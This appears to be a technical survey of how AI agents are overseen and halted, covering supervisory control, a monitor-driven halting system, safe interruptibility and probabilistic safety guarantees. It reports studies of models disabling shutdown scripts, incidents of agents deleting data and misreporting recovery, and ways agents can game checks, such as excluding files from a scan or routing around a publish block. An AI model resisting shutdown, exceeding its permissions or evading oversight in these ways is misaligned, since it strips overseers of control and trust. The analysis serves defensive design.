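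A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), explains how this works. A monitoring model reads the supervised model's reasoning and actions. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the inference engine checks whether the job may still run and refuses the request if it may not. The delay comes from a cache in that check, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

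Control Room stops an agent by refusing its next request to the model, so it doesn't force anything in the sense of Reniers and Cai. A major advantage is that this doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, and if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the engine refuses all requests by default. But a halted agent cannot clean up after itself. If the halt comes after an incident, the files stay on the staging server, and any tool call already running continues. Ending the release properly would require separate software to run the abort.

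The 35 seconds run from the decision to intervene, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. An agent that makes a call every two seconds could make 17 more calls in those 35 seconds. That delay may hardly matter for a long training run, but it is far too long for the release agent, which needs only one call to publish.

How useful a late halt is depends on what the agent can do before it arrives. Someone can restore a file under version control after ten wrong edits, but a halt can't undo the leak of a password that strangers have already copied. Irreversible actions therefore need a check that can refuse them before they run. Halting can also cause damage, for example by interrupting a database migration halfway through, so designers should decide in advance where a subgoal can safely stop.

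### The two-phase rollout

Gu and Zhu reached a similar conclusion by computation. The release agent in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* tests and scans a patch, asks a person for approval and starts a rollout to production. At any time an incident may freeze all releases, and no release may go live during a freeze. They computed the maximally permissive supervisor for five versions of this system:

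| Version | Can the supervisor refuse completion of a rollout? | Does any release go live? |
|---|---|---|
| One phase, no abort, freezes never end | yes | no |
| The same with an abort | yes | no |
| One phase, with an abort, freezes can end | yes | yes |
| The same | no | no |
| Two phases, with an abort, freezes can end | no, but it can refuse "publish" | yes |

In the first version, a freeze can leave a rollout or an approval stuck permanently, so a nonblocking supervisor has to prevent approvals. The abort in the second version resolves a stuck rollout but not an unused approval. Once freezes can end, the approval becomes usable again and releases go live.

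These three versions assume that the supervisor can prevent a rollout from completing once it has started. In practice, the deployment infrastructure completes it without the supervisor's approval, and the fourth version takes this into account. While any rollout is under way, an incident followed by completion would break the rule, and the supervisor can't prevent either event. It can still abort the rollout, but completion may happen first. A safe supervisor must therefore refuse every rollout, even if the designer doesn't require that runs be able to finish.

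The fifth version splits the rollout. The infrastructure first carries the files to a staging area, and a separate step publishes them. The supervisor can refuse the publishing step during a freeze, so it can allow rollouts again. Of the system's 32 reachable states, the supervisor has to exclude only the two in which a release has gone live during a freeze. So safe deployment requires a step that the supervisor can still refuse after the rollout has begun. The small release plant already has this form, with "upload" as the first phase and "publish" as the second.

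Forcing termination would also solve the problem in the fourth version. If the overseer could force the abort the moment an incident occurs, the rollout would never complete during a freeze. Gu and Zhu don't consider this, and an engineer would have good reason to prefer their solution, because refusing doesn't require the overseer to act before the infrastructure does.

The split shortens the dangerous window but does not eliminate it. In the model, publishing is instantaneous, and Gu and Zhu require that no outside event come between the harness's permission and the effect of the action. If publishing actually takes thirty seconds, an incident can still occur in that time. The designer should therefore make the last, irreversible step as short as possible.

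### Interrupting an option for a better one

Reinforcement learning has its own theory of ending a behavior early, developed for performance. Sutton, Precup and Singh considered an agent that runs an option o and reaches state s before o has terminated. Let Q(s, o) be the expected future reward if the agent continues with o, and V(s) the expected future reward if it drops o and lets its upper-level policy choose again. They proved that an agent that interrupts whenever

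Q(s, o) < V(s)

does at least as well from every state as one that always lets options run to the end. It does strictly better from any state where it has some chance of interrupting.

Interruption helps because the agent swaps a continuation worth Q(s, o) for one worth more, and doing the same at each later opportunity loses nothing. In one example, a robot moves between landmarks with one controller for each landmark. Without interruption, it visits each landmark on its route exactly, but interruption lets it switch to the next controller as soon as doing so has a higher value, so it cuts the corners.

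This result concerns reward, and applying it can lead an agent to do the opposite of what an overseer wants. Suppose the release agent earns 10 for any publication and nothing for an abort. After an incident, it has begun a careful cleanup that ends in an abort. Continuing is worth 0, and choosing again is worth 10 because the agent would choose to publish. Under the theorem, the agent should interrupt the cleanup. Adding a penalty of 50 for bad releases doesn't change this if someone detects only one in ten, because publishing a bad release is still worth 10 − 5 = 5 on average.

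A designer could make interruption favor safety by adding a large enough penalty to the reward. But the result would still hold only on average, not in every run, and only if Q and V are accurate.

### Learned termination

Agents can also learn when their options should end. In *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2017), Bacon, Harb and Precup derived how the expected reward changes when training adjusts the termination condition β. For each state s that the agent reaches while running option o, training moves β(s) in proportion to

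V(s) − Q(s, o).

An option becomes more likely to end in states where continuing is worse than choosing again, and less likely to end where continuing is better. This is a gradual version of the interruption rule of Sutton and colleagues.

The termination update in option-critic tends to shrink options to single steps, a well-known defect. If the upper level always picks the best option, the state value V(s) equals the highest option value Q(s, o), so V(s) − Q(s, o) is never negative and training can only make options end sooner. Bacon and colleagues countered this by adding a small bonus for continuing. Harb, Bacon and colleagues later interpreted such a term as a "deliberation cost", a penalty for each new choice the agent makes.

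These settings determine how often an overseer of subgoals can make a decision. If the options collapse to single steps, it becomes an overseer of actions. A high deliberation cost makes options run longer, so the overseer may wait a long time between decisions. No one has chosen the stopping points for safety in either case, so a designer who relies on learned termination should also limit how long an option can run, and training should not be able to change that limit.

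### Learning from being interrupted

An agent that keeps learning while people interrupt it may learn to avoid the interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important and earns more reward. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. The robot may learn to underestimate the reward for going outside and stay indoors, which nobody intended.

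Whether it does so depends on the learning rule. Suppose sorting earns 6, fetching earns 10, and a shutdown earns 0. Two standard rules estimate the value of going outside from what can happen next:

- **Sarsa** uses the action that the robot actually takes next, including the shutdown that the person imposes. Its estimate tends towards 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 0 = 5, so the robot stays inside.
- **Q-learning** uses the best action available next, whether or not the robot gets to take it. Its estimate tends towards 10, so the robot goes outside.

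Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it converges to the behavior that would be best without them. They proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and showed that ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to update on the action the agent would have chosen instead of the one imposed on it. The proofs require interruptions to fail occasionally so that the agent can still learn what happens without them, though these failures may become ever rarer.

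Language-model agents mostly learn by policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of whatever the agent did in well-rewarded runs, so in this respect they resemble Sarsa. If a forced abort earns less reward than a finished task, training discourages whatever tends to precede an abort. That could include careless uploading, which should be discouraged, but also mentioning the incident in text the overseer can read.

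Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from being stopped. It does not guarantee that the stop will come in time, and it assumes that the overseer can stop the agent.

### Language-model agents and instructions to stop

When people say they are stopping an agent, they are often only sending it a request to stop. In supervisory control, that request is an event the agent observes, and the agent can still do anything it could do before.

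Agents often misjudge when a task is finished, even when nobody is trying to stop them. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorts the failures of several multi-agent systems into 14 types, including ending too early and failing to recognise that the conditions for ending have been met. A check that can refuse completion helps with the first of these, and a limit on how long the agent runs helps with the second.

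Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish tested whether models resist being shut down in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models a series of simple problems on a computer and announced partway through that the machine would shut down. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems, even when instructed not to interfere. In some conditions, a model did this in up to 97% of runs. The rate depended heavily on the prompt's wording, and models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their most important rules.

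The models' reason for resisting shutdown is less clear. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), reran the test with a prompt stating that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The resistance disappeared in the models they tested, which suggests that the models were pursuing their assigned task and not protecting themselves. All of these models are more than a year old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. For an overseer, the motive matters less than the agent's access to the shutdown script. A halt imposed from outside the agent's machine, by refusing its inference or tool calls, doesn't have this weakness.

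Two user reports show that an agent can carry on when the stop is only an instruction. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin described how Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze he had ordered, then wrongly told him the data couldn't be restored. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, described an OpenClaw agent that began deleting her emails. She told it to stop from her phone, but it continued until she ran to the computer and ended it. By her account, when the agent condensed its long history, it lost her original instruction to ask first. Single incidents can't show how common such failures are, but a block in the deletion tool would have prevented both, whether or not the agent remembered or followed its instructions.

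Ending one subgoal also leaves the agent free to choose the next. After a forced abort, the upper level may start the release again or pursue the same result through a differently named subgoal, as one agent did when it kept going after a software practitioner refused its requests. An overseer that can end subgoals therefore also needs to block either their restart or the actions that made the first attempt dangerous.

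## Guarantees when the agent is learned and the model is incomplete

Every guarantee so far concerns a plant whose states and events have been listed. The release plant has nine states and six events, but nobody has such a list for a real coding agent. Its developer may retrain it, its tools accept any text, and it uses services that the overseer's designer has never examined. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* points out that the set of possible tool-call events may even be infinite, because a call's fields can take unboundedly many values.

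Researchers have responded by leaving the agent out of the model, building supervisors from logs, measuring how wrong a model can be before the guarantee fails, and accepting guarantees that are probabilistic rather than certain.

### Letting the agent propose anything

The net in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* contains only actions and outside events, and its supervisor maintains safety whatever sequence of actions the language model proposes. A developer can therefore retrain or replace the model without recomputing the supervisor.

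Let L be the set of sequences the plant can generate when the agent may propose any action at any time, and let L′ be the subset that a particular trained agent can generate. Under the same supervisor, every run in L′ is also a run in L, so a supervisor that is safe on L is also safe on L′, however the agent was trained.

The nonblocking guarantee doesn't carry over in the same way to a trained agent, because the agent may never propose the "abort" that would let it finish after an incident.

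Open-ended text is manageable if the designer sorts it into finitely many classes. For example, the net can represent an email by its class and leave out its content. This makes the plant finite, but the guarantee then depends on whatever assigns the class.

The tools still need a model. If the staging service gains a feature that publishes uploaded files automatically after an hour, the files will go public even though the harness can still block "publish". The new feature breaks one of the four assumptions that connect the net to the real system.

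This approach also suits an overseer of primitive actions much better than an overseer of subgoal starts. If the agent may do anything once a subgoal has begun, any subgoal that gives it access to the "publish" tool could end in a bad release. The overseer of subgoals would have to refuse every such subgoal, or rely on other software to limit which tools the agent can use during each one.

### Building a supervisor from data

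Liu and colleagues ask when a designer can build a supervisor without knowing the plant. The designer has three finite sets of event sequences:

- D, the sequences somebody has observed;
- Dₘ, the observed sequences that completed a task;
- D⁻, the sequences that the designer knows to be impossible.

Many different plants could fit these data, and the supervisor has to work for all of them. Let K be the set of sequences in Dₘ that the specification allows. A nonblocking supervisor that achieves exactly K on every such plant exists if and only if, for every history s in K̄ and every uncontrollable event u,

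su ∈ K̄ ∪ D⁻.

In ordinary controllability, the designer can ignore su if the plant cannot generate it. Here, the designer must also know that su is impossible, because one of the plants that fit the data generates every string outside D⁻, and the supervisor has to be safe for that plant too.

Suppose the release agent's log contains one clean release and one release that the agent aborted after an incident. These two histories and all their beginnings make up the seven allowed histories. If the overseer can refuse everything except "incident" and "done", there are 14 continuations to check, two for each history. The log contains only an incident after the upload and "done" after the publication, so the designer has to know that the other 12 are impossible.

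Most of these sequences are easy to rule out, since a release cannot be done before it has started. But in one of them, "start, upload, publish, incident", the scanner finds the password only after publication. A thousand clean releases in the log would not rule this out.

If any event is uncontrollable, no finite log is enough by itself. Adding an uncontrollable event to a longest history in K̄ produces a history too long to be in K̄, so it must be in D⁻. The designer therefore always needs some knowledge of what is impossible, which has to come from understanding the tools.

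More observations can even make the condition harder to meet, because each new history in K̄ adds continuations to check. If the data don't suffice, the designer can look for a smaller set of tasks for which they do. In the robot example, one log contains the safe routes a-c-b and b-c-f, and also shows the disturbance d carrying the robot into danger after a and c. The data don't suffice for both routes, but they do for b-c-f alone, because the designer knows that d cannot occur along it.

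The overseer's placement determines what D⁻ has to contain. If the overseer can refuse every tool call, D⁻ concerns only tool results and outside events, so it stays valid when the developer retrains the agent. If the overseer controls only subgoal starts, tool calls are uncontrollable too, and D⁻ would need entries such as "after an incident, the agent never publishes". Such entries describe learned behavior, so the next training run could make them false.

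### Measuring how wrong the model may be

A designer who doubts a model of the plant can ask how much the plant may differ from it before the supervisor fails. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) represents these differences as extra transitions in the plant. It describes a supervisor's robustness by the largest sets of extra transitions under which the supervisor still enforces its safety rule. The supervisor also tolerates every subset of these sets, because removing transitions can only remove runs.

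In *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a factory machine that puts finished parts into a buffer with room for one. The supervisor tolerates a fault in which the machine fails to load a part, but not a failed unloading, in which the "out" event occurs but the part stays in the buffer. The supervisor then treats the buffer as empty and lets in another part, which overflows it.

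The equivalent for a release agent is an abort that returns a success message but leaves the files on the staging server. If the supervisor then treats the incident as closed and lets the agent restart, it may allow the old files to be published.

Shih and colleagues also analysed a model of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave some patients fatal overdoses. The model's safety rule holds if the operator presses "enter" repeatedly, but can fail if the operator selects the electron beam and then changes the selection. This matches the fault behind the real accidents, which the original model of the operator left out.

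The main difficulty is the number of possible deviations. Even the small factory example has 2¹⁰¹ sets of extra transitions, most of them physically impossible. Shih and colleagues therefore had a language model list the plausible transitions, then used a program to check every combination of them. The check is exact for the listed transitions, but the lists were unreliable. For a communication protocol, GPT-5.2 listed 16 transitions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed 168, and only five appeared on both lists. The researchers judged 60 of Claude's transitions to be feasible, so GPT-5.2 missed at least 55 feasible ones. With Claude's longer list, the program did not finish within 24 hours.

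In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) search simulations for small deviations that break a requirement. The search can prove that a controller is fragile by finding such a deviation, but failing to find one does not prove that the controller is robust.

### How small risks add up

If a designer accepts that violations will sometimes occur, the length of the task becomes critical. Suppose an agent works through 50 subgoals, and each is safe with probability 99%, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are safe is

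0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60.5%,

so about two tasks in five contain a violation.

A 99% safety rate per primitive action would be a far weaker guarantee than 99% per subgoal. If each subgoal takes 20 actions, one subgoal is safe with probability 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%. The whole task of 1,000 actions is safe with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about once in 23,000 runs. To match 99% per subgoal, each action would have to be safe with probability 0.99^(1/20) ≈ 99.95%. A safety rate is therefore hard to interpret without its unit and the number of those units in a task.

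These calculations assume that violations are independent. If they aren't, an average 99% chance of avoiding a violation in each subgoal is compatible with anything from 50% to 99% for a whole task of 50 subgoals. The figure is 50% if no run contains more than one violation, because the 50 risks of 1% then add up to 50%. It is 99% if all the violations fall in the same 1% of runs, perhaps because the agent misread the rule at the start. For 1,000 actions at 99% each, the range is 0% to 99%.

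The 60.5% lower bound holds if each subgoal is safe with probability at least 99% after every safe history that could come before it, which is a weaker assumption than independence. An average over test runs doesn't establish this assumption.

### What is known about dependence

Errors in real agents depend on each other. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found correlated errors in runs of up to 50 steps with four models. They also show that an agent's confidence can be accurate for each step while the confidence computed for the whole run is wrong. Averaging over all stages hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run.

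One source of dependence is the agent's record of its own mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so they only had to execute. The models made more mistakes when their context contained earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models think before answering reduced it.

For a safety rule, this effect is mostly indirect. An error that breaks no rule, such as noting down the wrong database, can make a later violation more likely. How much a first violation raises the chance of a second hardly matters, because the rule is already broken.

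Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced such chains in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using Claude to annotate them. The original fault typically appeared less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy, so restoring an earlier state would only have repeated it. Because all of these runs failed, they don't show how often early faults are harmless.

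Researchers have not agreed on a formula for how the risk grows. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes small error rates compounding across dependent steps until runs almost always fail. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats the assumption that errors compound independently as a useful baseline but not a confirmed law, and suggests that runs tend either to go well or to fail completely.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time fitted the data well, but Ord later revised this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. When the failure rate declines during a task, a constant-rate model fitted to the task length at which agents succeed half the time underestimates their success on longer tasks and overestimates it on shorter ones. A designer who uses that model to find the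 task length with 99% success will therefore choose one that is too long. Ord's data concern task success, and safety violations may follow a different curve.

### Bounds that carry over to the whole task

Some methods prove a probability for each subgoal in a form that a designer can safely multiply. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, use a simulated robot that moves through nine rooms, with a neural network policy for each move between neighboring rooms. For each policy, a program constructs a certificate, which is a function C of the robot's state. If ρ is the promised probability of success, then

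- C is at most 1 wherever the robot may start;
- C is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state;
- C falls on average with each step until the robot reaches its target, except where C is already at least 1/(1 − ρ).

If a quantity starts at 1 and tends to fall, the probability that it ever reaches 1/(1 − ρ) is at most 1 − ρ. The robot therefore reaches its target safely with probability at least ρ.

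This holds from every state in the starting area, however the robot got there, so the designer can multiply the values along a route without assuming independence. One route of four moves has a guarantee of

0.88 · 0.84 · 0.75 · 0.62 ≈ 34%.

VeRecycle also deals with a change in the environment, such as a water spill that makes the robot's movements unpredictable in one room. Let m be the lowest value of C in the changed area. If m is at least 1, the old certificate still guarantees the smaller of ρ and 1 − 1/m, however the spill affects the robot's movements. The guarantee stays high if the robot was very unlikely to enter that room. In the example, the original route went through the room and lost its guarantee entirely, but a program found the 34% route without retraining anything. Updating the certificates took about a thousandth of the computation needed to certify them again. The method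 requires knowing where the change is.

A comparable certificate for a language-model agent would have to hold for every context in which the agent might begin a subgoal, and each context could include thousands of words of earlier work. Starting each subgoal in a fresh context, with input in a fixed format, would at least reduce the number of cases.

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tackle rooms whose dynamics nobody knows. For each exit, they train a policy together with a small abstract model of the room. The transition loss ℓ measures how far the model's predictions of the next abstract state are from what happens in the simulator, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The value of a policy is its probability of success, discounted by a factor γ for each step it takes. They prove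 that

|actual value − predicted value| ≤ ℓ / (r(1 − γ)),

where 1/r is the average length of an episode. They estimate ℓ from simulated runs, with a known probability that the estimate is too low.

A planner then treats each room as a single step, multiplies the predicted values along each route and picks the best route. It has to track which door the agent entered by, because the safe exit can depend on it. The planner may also send the agent into a room at places that were rare in training, so the bound for the whole task includes a factor for the largest mismatch between the entry points in training and those under the planner. This factor can be very large.

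The theorem gave no useful guarantee in the experiments. With γ = 0.99 and losses between 0.48 and 0.78, the bound on the error was at least 48, while the values lie between 0 and 1. The model's predictions were also poor. With nine rooms and three lives, it predicted a discounted value of 0.43, but the measured value was 0.01. The agent still reached its goal in 70% of those runs, but with 49 rooms it succeeded in under 3%, even with seven lives.

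*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) finds a similar trade-off between scale and precision and describes a shift towards probabilistic bounds on single steps. A designer would still have to combine these bounds across a whole task.

Another approach is to base the proof entirely on the lower level. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey physical systems in which a language model adjusts goals and limits while a fast conventional controller keeps the system stable. They treat a wrong output from the language model as a disturbance that is usually small, and present the resulting stability argument as a design template, not a theorem. Treating errors this way makes sense when a target temperature is slightly off, but choosing "publish" when the right choice was "abort" isn't a small disturbance, so something at the lower level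 still has to reject that choice.

### Training against a constraint

All these probabilities describe an agent as it was when measured. If training continues under a constraint, the agent may learn to get around it.

The lower level is usually rewarded for passing the test that marks a subgoal as complete. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) warns that optimising imperfect measures of progress can lead an agent away from the intended objective. If the subgoal is "get a scan report with no passwords", the agent can pass the test either by removing the password or by excluding the file that contains it from the scan.

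Formally checking a completion test helps only partly. In *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026), a language model writes the completion tests and a solver checks them. A test must pass at some point in every run that completes the whole mission, and there must be some runs in which it never passes. These conditions rule out tests that miss real successes and tests that always pass. But "the scan report lists no passwords" could meet both conditions and still pass when a file was excluded from the scan. A better test would also check which files the scanner read.

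At the upper level, training favors subgoals that pass the overseer's check. In Gorbov and colleagues' work, robots learned to propose subgoals that scored as safe but that the lower level could not reach. A language model can pass more easily by giving the same work a different name. In Google's small training run, a penalty on the model's reasoning made it mention shortcuts less often but not take fewer of them. A filter on subgoal descriptions could likewise change the descriptions without changing the work. Constraints can also disappear without any penalty. *The Horizon Gap* notes that training a method to compress an agent's history for task performance does not reward keeping a safety rule that hasn't come up yet.

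A supervisor of tool calls is less exposed to this, because renaming a subgoal doesn't change the calls. As long as the supervisor's model is right, training cannot produce a violation, because the guarantee covers every call the agent could propose. But training can make the agent much better at finding places where the model is wrong.

Suppose that copying the files to a public mirror has the same effect as publishing them, but the harness doesn't classify it as "publish". Before training, the agent does this after one incident in a thousand, so a test at that point would show the system to be 99.9% safe. If the agent earns the full reward for a release whenever it copies the files, and each round of training doubles the odds that it will do so, the rate rises to about 51% after ten rounds and 99.9% after twenty.

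How a designer should treat a rare deviation therefore depends on whether the agent can cause it. The designer can reasonably assign a low probability to a disk failure. But if the agent can cause a deviation and gains reward from it, the designer should assume it will happen and measure the probabilities again after each round of training.
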